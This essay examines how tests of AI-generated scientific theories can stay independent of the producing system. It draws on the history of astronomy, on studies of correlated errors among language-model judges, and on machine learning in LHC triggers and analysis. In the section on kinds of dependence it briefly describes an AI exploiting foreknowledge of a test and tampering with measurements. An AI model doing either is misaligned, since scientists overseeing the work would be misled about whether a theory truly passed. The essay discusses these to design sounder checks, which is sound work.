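# Which tests of AI-produced scientific theories stay independent of the AI that produced them

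## How were successful but false theories exposed, and what changes when an AI system writes the theory?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose scientific hypotheses, write programs to analyse data and, in some laboratories, choose and carry out experiments. Their hypotheses need testing like any others, but testing is difficult because a theory can predict well, contain no contradiction and still be false. Scientists have accepted such theories for decades and, in the case of Earth-centred astronomy, for about fourteen centuries. They rejected them largely because of measurements that the theory's author had little or no control over. If the same AI system proposes a theory and also helps to build the apparatus or interpret the data, scientists can't assume that the measurements are independent of the theory's author.

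### Theories that fit and are false

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called a theory empirically adequate if its claims about observable things and events are true, whether or not its claims about unobservable things are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that this covers every observable event, past and future, including those that nobody will ever record. The philosopher Gideon Rosen contrasted this with the weaker claim that a theory fits everything observed so far, and pointed out that existing evidence cannot favour the stronger claim over the weaker one. Because anybody can check only the weaker claim, "empirically adequate" has that weaker sense from here on.

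Ptolemy's astronomy, from second-century Alexandria, is the standard example of a successful but false theory. In it, the Earth stands still, and each planet moves on a small circle (an epicycle) whose centre travels round a larger one (a deferent). People used it because it worked. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *A Modern Almagest*, reckons that a slightly corrected version with only ten circles is more than accurate enough for naked-eye astronomy. The tables sixteenth-century astronomers had were less accurate and could misplace Mars by 5 degrees, about ten times the width of the full Moon. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, but Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, calculated the planets' true positions by computer and found errors of about the same size before and after Copernicus. According to Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, when the Danish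 astronomer Tycho Brahe compared four planets with the tables, the Ptolemaic figures were closer for Venus and Saturn and the Copernican ones were closer for Mars and Jupiter.

Neither Ptolemy's theory nor its rival fit every observation exactly. Rushkin (2015), in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*, notes that Ptolemy's system could have matched the observations perfectly if the planets' true orbits had been perfect circles. The misfit therefore came from the shape of the orbits. The theory's main false claim, that a motionless Earth sits at the centre, did not make its predicted positions less accurate.

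A check for internal consistency would not have helped either. For an outer planet such as Mars, Ptolemy's deferent corresponds to the planet's orbit round the Sun and his epicycle to the Earth's orbit, so redrawing the same circles roughly converts his system into the Sun-centred one, or the reverse. A contradiction in the geometry of one would reappear in the other. More generally, consistency concerns only how a theory's claims fit together, so a carefully built false theory can be as consistent as a true one. In mathematics, a proof from agreed axioms settles the matter. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) points out that the natural sciences have no agreed axioms, and that even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity do not fit together.

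### Four routes to exposure

False theories that fit have come to grief in four main ways.

Precision measurement means measuring a predicted quantity more and more finely until the residual, the difference between the measured and predicted values, is clearly larger than the measurement error. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun moves forward 38 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory of gravity predicted.

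New instruments reveal things that nobody could observe when the theory was formed. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the Moon's. This would be impossible if Venus were always closer to the Earth than the Sun is, as Ptolemy's theory held.

A theory can be tested in a new regime, meaning a range of conditions, such as speed, temperature or scale, where nobody has yet checked it. In 1900, physicists in Berlin measured heat radiation at longer wavelengths than before and found that Wilhelm Wien's formula, which had fitted the shorter wavelengths, failed there.

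Unification across sciences means checking whether different sciences agree about the same thing. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat loss that the planet was tens of millions of years old. Geologists studying the rocks concluded that they had taken far longer to form, and radioactive dating later confirmed the geologists' view.

In these cases, the people who made the measurements did not get their apparatus or calculations from the theory's author. Ptolemy had been dead for over fourteen centuries when Galileo pointed a telescope at Venus, and the geologists did not learn to read strata from Kelvin. The Berlin case is the least clear-cut because Wien had helped propose the heated cavity used as the radiation source, but other people built it and took the long-wavelength readings.

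Mercury's orbit shows most clearly how a test can be separate from the theory's author. *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005) reports that Le Verrier used 397 sightings made at the Paris Observatory between 1801 and 1842, along with 14 transits of Mercury across the Sun. The May transits revealed the effect because they required much larger corrections to Mercury's calculated position than the November ones did, and the corrections grew with time, according to *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011). Le Verrier calculated that the other planets should turn Mercury's orbit by 526.7 arcseconds a century. He used Newton's law, since a prediction has to come from the theory under test, but he worked out the result himself instead of relying on Newton for it. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb redid the work with better data and found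 an unexplained residual of about 43 arcseconds a century.

The residual did not show what was wrong. Uranus had also strayed from its predicted path, and Le Verrier had explained that within Newton's theory by calculating the position of an unknown planet, Neptune, which observers found in 1846 within a degree of his prediction. The fault lay in an auxiliary assumption, a claim outside the theory that the prediction also needs, in this case the list of planets. Le Verrier tried the same solution for Mercury. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) describes how a country doctor named Lescarbault reported a body crossing the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier questioned him in person, then spent years searching for the planet, which he called Vulcan and which does not exist. The astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law instead. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*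 (Berche and Medina, 2024) describes how he changed the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016, which fit Mercury's orbit but gave wrong predictions for the other planets. The residual remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity accounted for it in 1915. Berche and Medina quote a modern value of 42.56 ± 0.94 arcseconds for the residual, and relativity gives about 43.

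### The measurement chain

Getting from a question about a theory to a verdict on it takes eight steps, and a mistake at any of them can produce a wrong verdict. Tycho's attempt in the 1580s to decide between Ptolemy and Copernicus is simple enough to follow through all eight. *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* (Gingerich, 2011) describes this attempt.

1. Choice of test. The two systems put Mars in nearly the same places in the sky but at different distances. Ptolemy's Mars never comes closer to the Earth than the Sun is; Copernicus's comes to half that distance. Tycho decided to measure the distance when Mars stood opposite the Sun.
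2. Derivation of the prediction. A nearby planet seems to shift against the stars when the observer moves, and this shift, the parallax, gives its distance. On the Copernican view the turning Earth carries an observer sideways by thousands of kilometres between evening and morning. To know how large a shift to expect, Tycho needed the distance to the Sun. The figure that all astronomers then accepted was 20 times too small, so he expected a shift within reach of his instruments, when the real one was far too small for the naked eye.
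3. Design and building of apparatus. A first attempt in December 1582 failed because his instruments were not good enough. He built steadier ones, among them an armillary, a graduated ring 2.7 metres across with two sighting arms.
4. Calibration. In January 1585 he got a negative parallax, which would put Mars farther away than infinity. He suspected the air, which bends light near the horizon and lifts Mars and the comparison stars by different amounts. So he drew up two tables of corrections, one from the Sun and one from the stars. The solar table depended on a theory of the Sun's motion into which he had put the same wrong distance.
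5. Operation and data selection. Having rejected the 1585 result as absurd, he observed again in March 1587. The method called for sightings soon after sunset, with Mars low in the east, and shortly before sunrise, with Mars low in the west.
6. Data reduction. To turn the raw angles into a parallax he had to pick one of his two tables, and he picked the solar one.
7. Statistical inference. This step asks whether a result is large compared with the scatter of the readings. Tycho had no formal statistics, but his typical error was 2 arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree) or less. The fault in the solar table was a systematic error, one that shifts every reading the same way and does not average out, so more nights of the same kind would only have made him surer.
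8. Interpretation. The parallax matched the Copernican distance, and Tycho wrote to several correspondents that he had established how close Mars comes. He did not become a Copernican. He thought the Earth too sluggish to move, and in his own system, where Mars circles the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, Mars comes just as near.

Tycho was right about Ptolemy, but his measurement was worthless because its agreement with Copernicus came entirely from errors in the solar table. He discovered this when he used the armillary to make another table, from Jupiter, and he then stopped mentioning the result. The wrong solar distance had entered both the prediction and the calibration. The whole profession believed that distance, so a colleague reading his letters had no reason to object. Tycho caught the mistake because he had a second way of calibrating, which started from direct sightings instead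 of his theory of the Sun.

### Cheap ideas and slow tests

As of late 2026, AI systems contribute a good deal to science, though unevenly. King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sorts them into four overlapping classes. Predictive programs such as AlphaFold, which has supplied structures for more than 200 million proteins, answer questions that people put to them. Agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions such as running code or operating an instrument, search the literature, propose hypotheses and analyse data. Self-driving laboratories choose and run the next experiment within limits that people set. The last class, the "AI Scientist", would combine all of this in one loop of hypothesis, experiment and revision. King is an enthusiast who built two early robot scientists, Adam and Eve, so his judgement that no system yet matches a first-rate human scientist carries some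 weight. People still mostly choose the field, the instruments and the permitted actions.

These systems have made proposing a theory much easier than testing one. *Conjecture Machines*, a July 2026 essay from Google DeepMind, is the fullest recent statement of this. Its lead example is José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Before publishing the answer, he put the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's hypothesis-writing agent. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, with his own at the top. But anybody could recognise the top answer as the right one only because his team had already done the years of laboratory work. Testing has not sped up to match. Cells still take as long to grow, and automated laboratories are expensive, at an early stage and suitable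 only for some fields. The essay makes an exception for mathematics and computer science, where a computer can check a formal proof.

Google DeepMind is an interested party because it makes Co-Scientist and, in the essay, asks governments to pay for access to agents and for more laboratory capacity. The essay rests on interviews with ten of the company's own researchers and a handful of cases, and gives no count of how many AI hypotheses are waiting for a test. Cornelio and colleagues had described the same bottleneck a year earlier, and Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, writes that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily grow as fast as the number of AI-generated ideas. He is one of Cornelio's co-authors, so the two sources count as a single further opinion. The size of the gap between ideas and testing capacity is unknown, but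 its existence seems hard to dispute, given how long cells take to grow.

One consequence is more false theories that fit the data. Cornelio and colleagues worry that programs that search for formulas to match a data set produce candidates faster than anyone can pick out the meaningful ones. Such a program might return something like Hall's exponent if it had data only for Mercury. Astronomers could reject Hall's exponent quickly because they already had good orbits for the other planets. A formula like Hall's could last a long time in a field where data are scarce and each new measurement takes months.

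The other consequence is that one AI system may carry out several steps of the chain. When tests are scarce, the obvious remedy is to automate them, and Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories. Newton could not have done Le Verrier's arithmetic, but the AI system that proposed a theory (the producing system) may well be able to derive the prediction and write the code that reduces the data, and a laboratory short of time has a strong reason to let it. A test can go wrong even if the physical world is not trying to deceive anyone, which is why King argues that science suits AI. Tycho went wrong about Mars because the same bad number was in both his prediction and his calibration. A producing system that handles both steps could make the same mistake, perhaps without anyone making a second table.

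## What makes a test independent of the system that produced the theory?

Tycho's trouble with Mars illustrates a general problem, which is that nobody can test a theory entirely on its own. Pierre Duhem described this problem in physics in the early twentieth century, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. To get a prediction from a theory, a physicist has to add auxiliary assumptions, and if the prediction fails, the experiment shows only that something in the whole set is wrong. One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Combined with assumptions about how water and air attract and repel the projectiles, the theory implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault compared the speeds and found that light is slower in water. Duhem agreed that this refuted Newton's system as a whole, but not the idea that light consists of projectiles,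 because physicists could have changed the other assumptions until a projectile theory fitted Foucault's result. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from the symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and inspect each wheel.

Interpreting an instrument's readings requires assumptions, which may concern the same subject as the theory being tested. Another of Duhem's cases is Otto Wiener's attempt to refute Franz Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. The claim seemed to predict light and dark bands on a photographic plate, and no such bands appeared. But to read the plate, Wiener had to make an assumption about light itself, that its intensity depends on the kinetic energy of the vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim survives if intensity depends on potential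 energy instead.

Philosophers call observations like this theory-laden. Norwood Russell Hanson, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend made the idea famous around 1960. If a reading presupposes a theory, it cannot settle a dispute between people who disagree about that theory.

### Theories inside the instruments

The usual reply is that an instrument may rest on theory as long as it is not the theory under test. Ian Hacking argues this from biology in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. Building a microscope takes optics, but few biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. They learn to tell real structures from artefacts mostly by handling specimens, for example by injecting fluid into a cell through a fine glass needle and watching where it goes. This skill took time to develop, and microscopists in the 1860s were still arguing about whether certain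 globules, which turned out not to be real, were real structures. The theory the microscope relies on is about light, not cells. Duhem had noticed that physiologists borrow their instruments from physics in this way, but he thought it made little logical difference. Hacking thinks it makes a good deal of difference, because a mistaken belief about cells cannot affect the optics.

In 1989 Peter Kosso proposed judging a test's independence by whether the theoretical claims that explain how the apparatus works depend for their truth on the theory under test. In *Testability and the Unity of Science* (2004), Sherrilyn Roush argues that this criterion rules out good tests. Suppose the theory is that all fluids expand when heated, and the experimenter measures temperature with a mercury thermometer. Mercury is a fluid, so the thermometer relies on an instance of the theory. But the experimenter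 can check the thermometer against electrical resistance, which changes with temperature and involves no expanding fluid. For Roush, the reasons for trusting the instrument must hold up whatever one believes about the theory. Even a theory that covered everything, including all possible apparatus, could face a fair test against a rival if both gave the same account of the apparatus.

Tycho's measurement of Mars meets all of these standards and was still worthless. The followers of Ptolemy and of Copernicus accepted the same wrong distance to the Sun, and Tycho's reasons for believing it did not depend on which side was right. The standards prevent a theory from being used to support itself, as Kosso and Roush intended, but they cannot prevent the same mistake from entering a test in two places.

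With an AI system, that second danger is the larger one. A system might propose a theory about proteins and then write the code that cleans up the microscope images used to test it. Optics has nothing to do with proteins, so the test would meet Hacking's requirement about subject matter. But a bias the system learned in training, such as a tendency to treat faint signals as noise, could affect both the theory and the code. Judging a test's independence therefore requires knowing where its parts came from, as well as what they are about. A test is independent in the sense used here if whatever led the system into error does not also make the test more likely to miss that error.

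### Three kinds of dependence

A shared error is a mistake, intentional or not, that occurs in both the theory and some step of the test. For example, *FinVeriQA* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer financial questions, compares two ways of checking answers after somebody has altered the figures in the agents' evidence. A checker that read the same altered evidence flagged only 35% of the answers, because the passage it consulted contained the wrong figure. A checker that used evidence from a separate source flagged 77%. Asking an agent the same question several times did not help either. The repeated answers agreed with each other as often as they had before the alteration, and none of them was correct.

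Foreknowledge means that the producing system can identify or guess which test its theory will face. It can then pick a theory that will pass, even if the apparatus is faultless, much as Asaph Hall picked his exponent to fit Mercury's orbit. An AI system can do this with many theories. If 5% of false theories pass a test, and the system can try 20 unrelated false theories on a copy of that test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

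The system that produced the theory may also influence the readings by operating the instrument, deciding which runs to discard or processing the raw data. This can be innocent, as when it drops a reading that looks wrong, which human experimenters also do. The extreme case is measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes the readings look right when the thing being measured is not.

Foreknowledge, influence and shared error call for different remedies. A laboratory can deal with foreknowledge by choosing the test after the theory is final and keeping the choice secret. It can deal with influence by putting the instrument and the raw data out of the system's reach. Neither precaution prevents shared error. A tester who has never heard of the theory, and whose instrument and data the system can't reach, will still pass the theory if she uses the same wrong number the system used.

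### Repeating a test

Scientists often repeat a measurement when they distrust the result, but whether this helps depends on how the instrument fails. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) uses probability theory to compare ways of supporting a hypothesis with instruments that may be unreliable. In its model, an instrument either is perfectly reliable or gives random results.

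Two positive results support a theory more strongly when they come from separate instruments than when they come from the same one. Suppose each instrument has an even chance of being worthless, a worthless one gives a positive result half the time, and a working one is always right. Two positive results from separate instruments then have a likelihood ratio of 9, meaning they are nine times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. Two from the same instrument have a ratio of only 5, because an instrument that was worthless in the first test is still worthless in the second.

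But Hartmann and Bovens (2001) also proved that two positive results from one instrument can be stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments. If an instrument has a 70% chance of being worthless, and worthless instruments give a positive result only a tenth of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 44 for one instrument used twice and about 28 for two separate ones. Because worthless instruments rarely give positive results, repeated positives from the same instrument are good evidence that it isn't guessing.

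This reversal depends on bad instruments failing at random. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) replaced the random instruments with systematically biased ones and found that separate sources regained their advantage, although allowing for partial independence complicated this result. In the extreme case, where an instrument has an even chance of being stuck on "yes", its first yes has a likelihood ratio of 2, and so do its first thousand yeses together. Ten separate instruments that all said yes would give a ratio of 1,024. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that in both models a bad instrument carries no information, so neither is a general rule. Still, a shared error behaves much more like a stuck instrument than like a random one, as Tycho's solar table did.

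### What a shared error costs

Suppose a true theory passes a test with probability 0.95, and the test, if independent, catches a false theory with probability 0.95. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real laboratory. If the system that produced the theory also helps run the test, there is a probability c that a shared error lets a false theory pass, whatever the test would otherwise have shown. A false theory then passes with probability c + 0.05 × (1 − c).

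If c is zero, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If c is 0.2, the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.24, or about 4, and the chance of exposing a false theory drops from 95% to 76%. Suppose one in ten of the theories an AI system proposes is true. A theory that passes then has a 68% chance of being true if the test is independent (c = 0), but only a 31% chance if the test has the shared error (c = 0.2).

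Adding more tests of the same kind barely helps. Three independent tests would expose a false theory 99.99% of the time, though at least one would also fail a true theory in 14% of cases. Three tests with the same shared error expose a false theory only 80% of the time, because in the other 20% all three miss the same problem. Passing all three then has a likelihood ratio of 4.3, hardly better than passing one, compared with nearly 7,000 for passing three independent tests.

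Excluding AI to keep a test independent may also make the test less sensitive, because AI systems can sometimes find a better design or pull a faint signal out of noisy data. Suppose a test that people carry out without AI catches only 60% of false theories. The AI-assisted test catches 76% when c is 0.2, and the human-only test does better only if c is above about 0.37.

| c | AI-assisted test catches | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Three AI-assisted tests, same shared error | AI-assisted and human-only tests together |
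|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 | 99.99% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 4.0 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.37 | 60% | 2.4 | 63% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 1.8 | 50% | 79% |

Using both kinds of test is better than using either alone at every value of c in the table. At c = 0.2, adding one mediocre human-only test raises the chance of exposure from 76% to 90%, while adding two more AI-assisted tests raises it only to 80%.

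The last column assumes that the two tests miss false theories for unrelated reasons. Excluding AI from a test does not guarantee this, because language models learn largely from what people have written. If a false belief is common in the scientific literature, as one about the Sun's distance was in Tycho's day, the model may reproduce it and the human experimenter may believe it too.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

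A cheaper way to lower c would be to have another company's model do the checking. This works only if large language models, the text-trained programs behind most AI agents, make different mistakes. Researchers have been measuring whether they do since 2025.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, began with the difficulty that good models agree a lot simply because they are both right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% of them even if their errors are unrelated. So they devised a measure called CAPA that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

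CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as expected, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more similar.

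They then had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam-style questions without seeing the answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for the marked models' accuracy. A judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model, from Meta, 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which was scored against a key, the Llama model got 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

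Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. The study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and could not show why the models converge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure on more models, the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if wrong answers were random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random wrong answers.

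Testing a theory with a model from a different maker may add little independence. On the 71-model leaderboard, sharing a maker raised the rate at which two models agreed on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13. On the larger leaderboard, the two effects were nearly the same size, at 7 and 5 points. A different company name also doesn't guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

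The pattern also holds for much newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. The three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, by a standard formula for correlated measurements. Across the six leading models in the study, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company (0.42 and 0.40).

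If two models err equally often, the correlation between their errors corresponds to c in the worked example. When one of the three judges from different companies is wrong, another is wrong too about 60% of the time, while an independent judge of the same accuracy would be wrong 8% of the time. A second model of this kind would therefore catch about 40% of the first one's mistakes, fewer than the hypothetical human-only test would.

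A less accurate model can be a better check. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and a group of small open-weight models (which anyone can download). The small models were right about two-thirds of the time. By a rough calculation from those figures, a small model would dispute a little over half of a leading model's wrong verdicts, but also about a third of its correct ones, so someone would have to investigate many false alarms.

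Larger panels do not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same level of correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with an expected total of less than one if they had been independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

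Some of these figures may overstate the problem. Several of the studies use multiple-choice questions, and Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest shared pattern among 24 models, apart from general skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model. Faulty answer keys would also make models look wrong together. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question whose official answer was B, but every model tested answered D. Letter preferences can't explain the results of Hossain and colleagues, however, who randomised the order of the responses, or those of *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave probabilities for 568 forecasting questions and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

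The best evidence that different models make different errors comes from a task that is more like checking an experiment. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check the work of AI agents against a list of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Overlap is not directly comparable with correlation, because it also depends on how often each model errs, but these figures are low and suggest that models may diverge more on long, open-ended work than on exam questions. Using a second model is also better than having a model check its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models answering questions about medical images accepted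 their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even when they weren't told which model had written them.

On this evidence, a second company's model is worth using but does not count as an independent checker. None of the studies measures what matters most for a laboratory, which is whether two models make the same mistakes when they design an apparatus, calibrate it or reduce its data. The value of c for a real experiment could therefore be well below the correlations reported here, or above them. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors on a small set of cases with trusted answers before relying on a panel, and a laboratory could do the same with experiments whose outcome it already knows. Until this is done, it would be prudent to give a second model's approval little weight. If c were 0.56, a pass in the worked example would have a likelihood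 ratio of 1.6 instead of 19.

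## Which parts of an experiment do AI systems already run?

The chance of a shared error in a real experiment depends on which of the eight steps AI carries out and what kind of AI it is. Physicists have long used small learned programs that each do one narrow job, such as deciding whether to keep the record of a particle collision. More recently, laboratories have begun letting agents built on large language models write analysis code and operate instruments. A program trained only on collision data has little in common with a language model that proposes a theory, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake. But an agent that writes the analysis code may run on the same model that proposed the theory, which would make a shared error more likely.

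In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) review machine learning in particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology. They find it in use at every stage of an experiment: collecting the data, reducing them to useful quantities, simulating what a theory predicts and drawing statistical conclusions. Mistakes in collecting the data are the hardest to undo.

### Choosing which collisions to keep

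The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva produces 40 million proton collisions a second. Its two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, generate data at rates on the order of 100 terabits a second, according to *Applications and Techniques for Fast Machine Learning in Science* (2021). This is too much to store, so a system called a trigger decides almost at once which collisions to record. *Anomaly Detection With Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2020) describes the two stages at CMS. Custom electronics first cut the 40 million collisions a second to 100,000, with less than 10 microseconds to decide on each. A computer farm then spends less than 300 milliseconds on each remaining collision and keeps about 1,000 a second, or about one in 40,000 of the original collisions.

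Machine learning has helped experiments select data for years. The *Machine Learning in High Energy Physics Community White Paper* (2018) reported that CMS already used it in the first stage of selection to estimate the momentum of muons (heavier relatives of the electron). *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) reported that machine learning selected roughly 70% of the data at LHCb, another LHC experiment.

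Most triggers look for something that physicists have specified in advance, such as jets (sprays of particles) with a large total momentum at right angles to the beam. A new particle that left some other trace could go unrecorded. CMS has therefore added two triggers, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that are trained on ordinary collisions and flag any that don't resemble them. In the 2025 version of AXOL1TL, a neural network compresses the description of a collision and rebuilds it from the compressed form. The collision's score is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt descriptions (*Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026*, 2026). Familiar collisions score low because the network rebuilds them well.

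These triggers are in full use. In 2024 they selected more than four billion collisions for storage, according to *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026), and the collisions that only they selected made up less than 1% of the first stage's output. The Z boson and other known particles show up clearly in AXOL1TL's selection, which is good evidence that the recorded data make physical sense but weak evidence that the trigger would catch an unknown particle. ATLAS has its own version, GELATO, for the 2026 run, and physicists are still preparing the first analyses of the 2024 CMS data, as *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) reports.

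A learned trigger can be biased in ways that nobody intended. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) found that both CMS triggers tended to give higher scores to collisions that produced more objects. They would therefore be more likely to miss a new process that produced only a few.

A fault in the trigger matters more than a similar fault later in the chain because nobody can recover a rejected collision. Tycho could try a second table of corrections on Mars because he still had his measured angles. If a trigger throws away the collisions that contradict a false theory, even a second team with its own software and no knowledge of the theory will find the same gap in the data.

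People supervise the trigger. *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020) describes physicists working in shifts to monitor its first stage, comparing its output with a software copy and certifying the data before anyone uses them. In 2018, faults in that stage alone ruled out only 0.016% of the collision data. These checks establish that the trigger is doing what its designers intended, but it could still discard data worth keeping that they didn't think of.

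### Losing sensitivity and adding bias

Software next uses the recorded signals to reconstruct particles and their energies and directions. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (Chen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) lists tracking, particle identification, calibration, data-quality monitoring and background rejection among the jobs that experiments use machine learning for. Grosso and colleagues argue that a learned program can do such a job badly without making the result wrong.

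Their example is a tagger, a program that picks out jets from a particular type of particle. If it finds 60% of those jets instead of 80%, physicists need more collisions to reach the same confidence, but the result stays valid as long as they know the figure is 60%. Suppose the collisions contain 1,000 such jets and the tagger finds 600. Physicists who know the figure is 60% divide 600 by 0.6 and get 1,000. If they wrongly believe it is 80%, they get 750, and collecting more data only makes them more confident in that number, so a false theory that predicted 750 would pass the test.

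A step that loses sensitivity only slows the experiment, but one that behaves differently from what the analysts assume biases the result. Grosso and colleagues describe several ways a learned program can bias the result rather than just lose sensitivity. A tagger's efficiency may depend on how many collisions happen at once, and the simulation used to train it may model that dependence incorrectly. Or the tagger may learn a quirk of the simulation that real jets don't have. It will then do well on simulated data but fail on real data in ways that standard checks can miss.

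Physicists also use simulation to derive predictions. Full simulation of a single collision in a detector takes 1 to 10 seconds of computing, and a thorough analysis may need one to ten billion of them, or roughly 30 to 3,000 years on a single processor. Learned surrogate models can be 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They are never exactly right, but Grosso and colleagues think them acceptable if physicists correct them against real data that wasn't used in training and carry the remaining uncertainty through to the result. A biased surrogate becomes a concern when it produces the training examples for another program that analyses the real data, because the same flaw is then in both the prediction and the data reduction, as the wrong solar distance was for Tycho.

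The distinction between losing sensitivity and adding bias matters mainly for avoiding false discoveries. It is less reassuring when the goal is to expose a false theory, because a less sensitive test misses more false theories. Physicists can usually measure the loss and state how large an effect they would have missed, but they can't do this for an effect nobody has imagined. Grosso and colleagues concede that nobody can fully validate a method on situations not yet observed, which is where new discoveries lie.

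### Analysis without a proof checker

In statistical inference, learned programs also replace probability calculations that are too complicated to do directly. Handing the whole analysis to an agent is a newer idea. The agent chooses a data set, writes the code, looks at the plots, fixes what seems wrong and reruns the code.

In mathematics an agent can work this way fairly safely, because a proof checker such as Lean will reject its bad attempts. Grosso and colleagues point out that physics has no equivalent. The correctness of an analysis is a matter of probability, depends on the field, and often becomes clear only in hindsight. If an agent underestimates the background, for example, the code still runs and the plot may look normal. Checking a complex analysis that an agent wrote can also be as hard as writing it by hand, which offsets some of the labour saved. They advise letting agents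 tune their methods only on simulated data and using the real data once, at the end, much as in a blind analysis.

In March 2026, Eric Moreno and colleagues published *AI agents can already autonomously perform experimental high energy physics*. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, cite it more narrowly, as an example of coding agents that reproduce computational results or carry out substantial parts of a data analysis. By that description, the agents work autonomously only after people have built the detector and recorded the data. In July, Grosso and colleagues wrote that fully autonomous analysis that reliably improves on its own intermediate results was still an open challenge, and that current systems need people to review the code, intermediate results and statistics.

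### Agents at the controls

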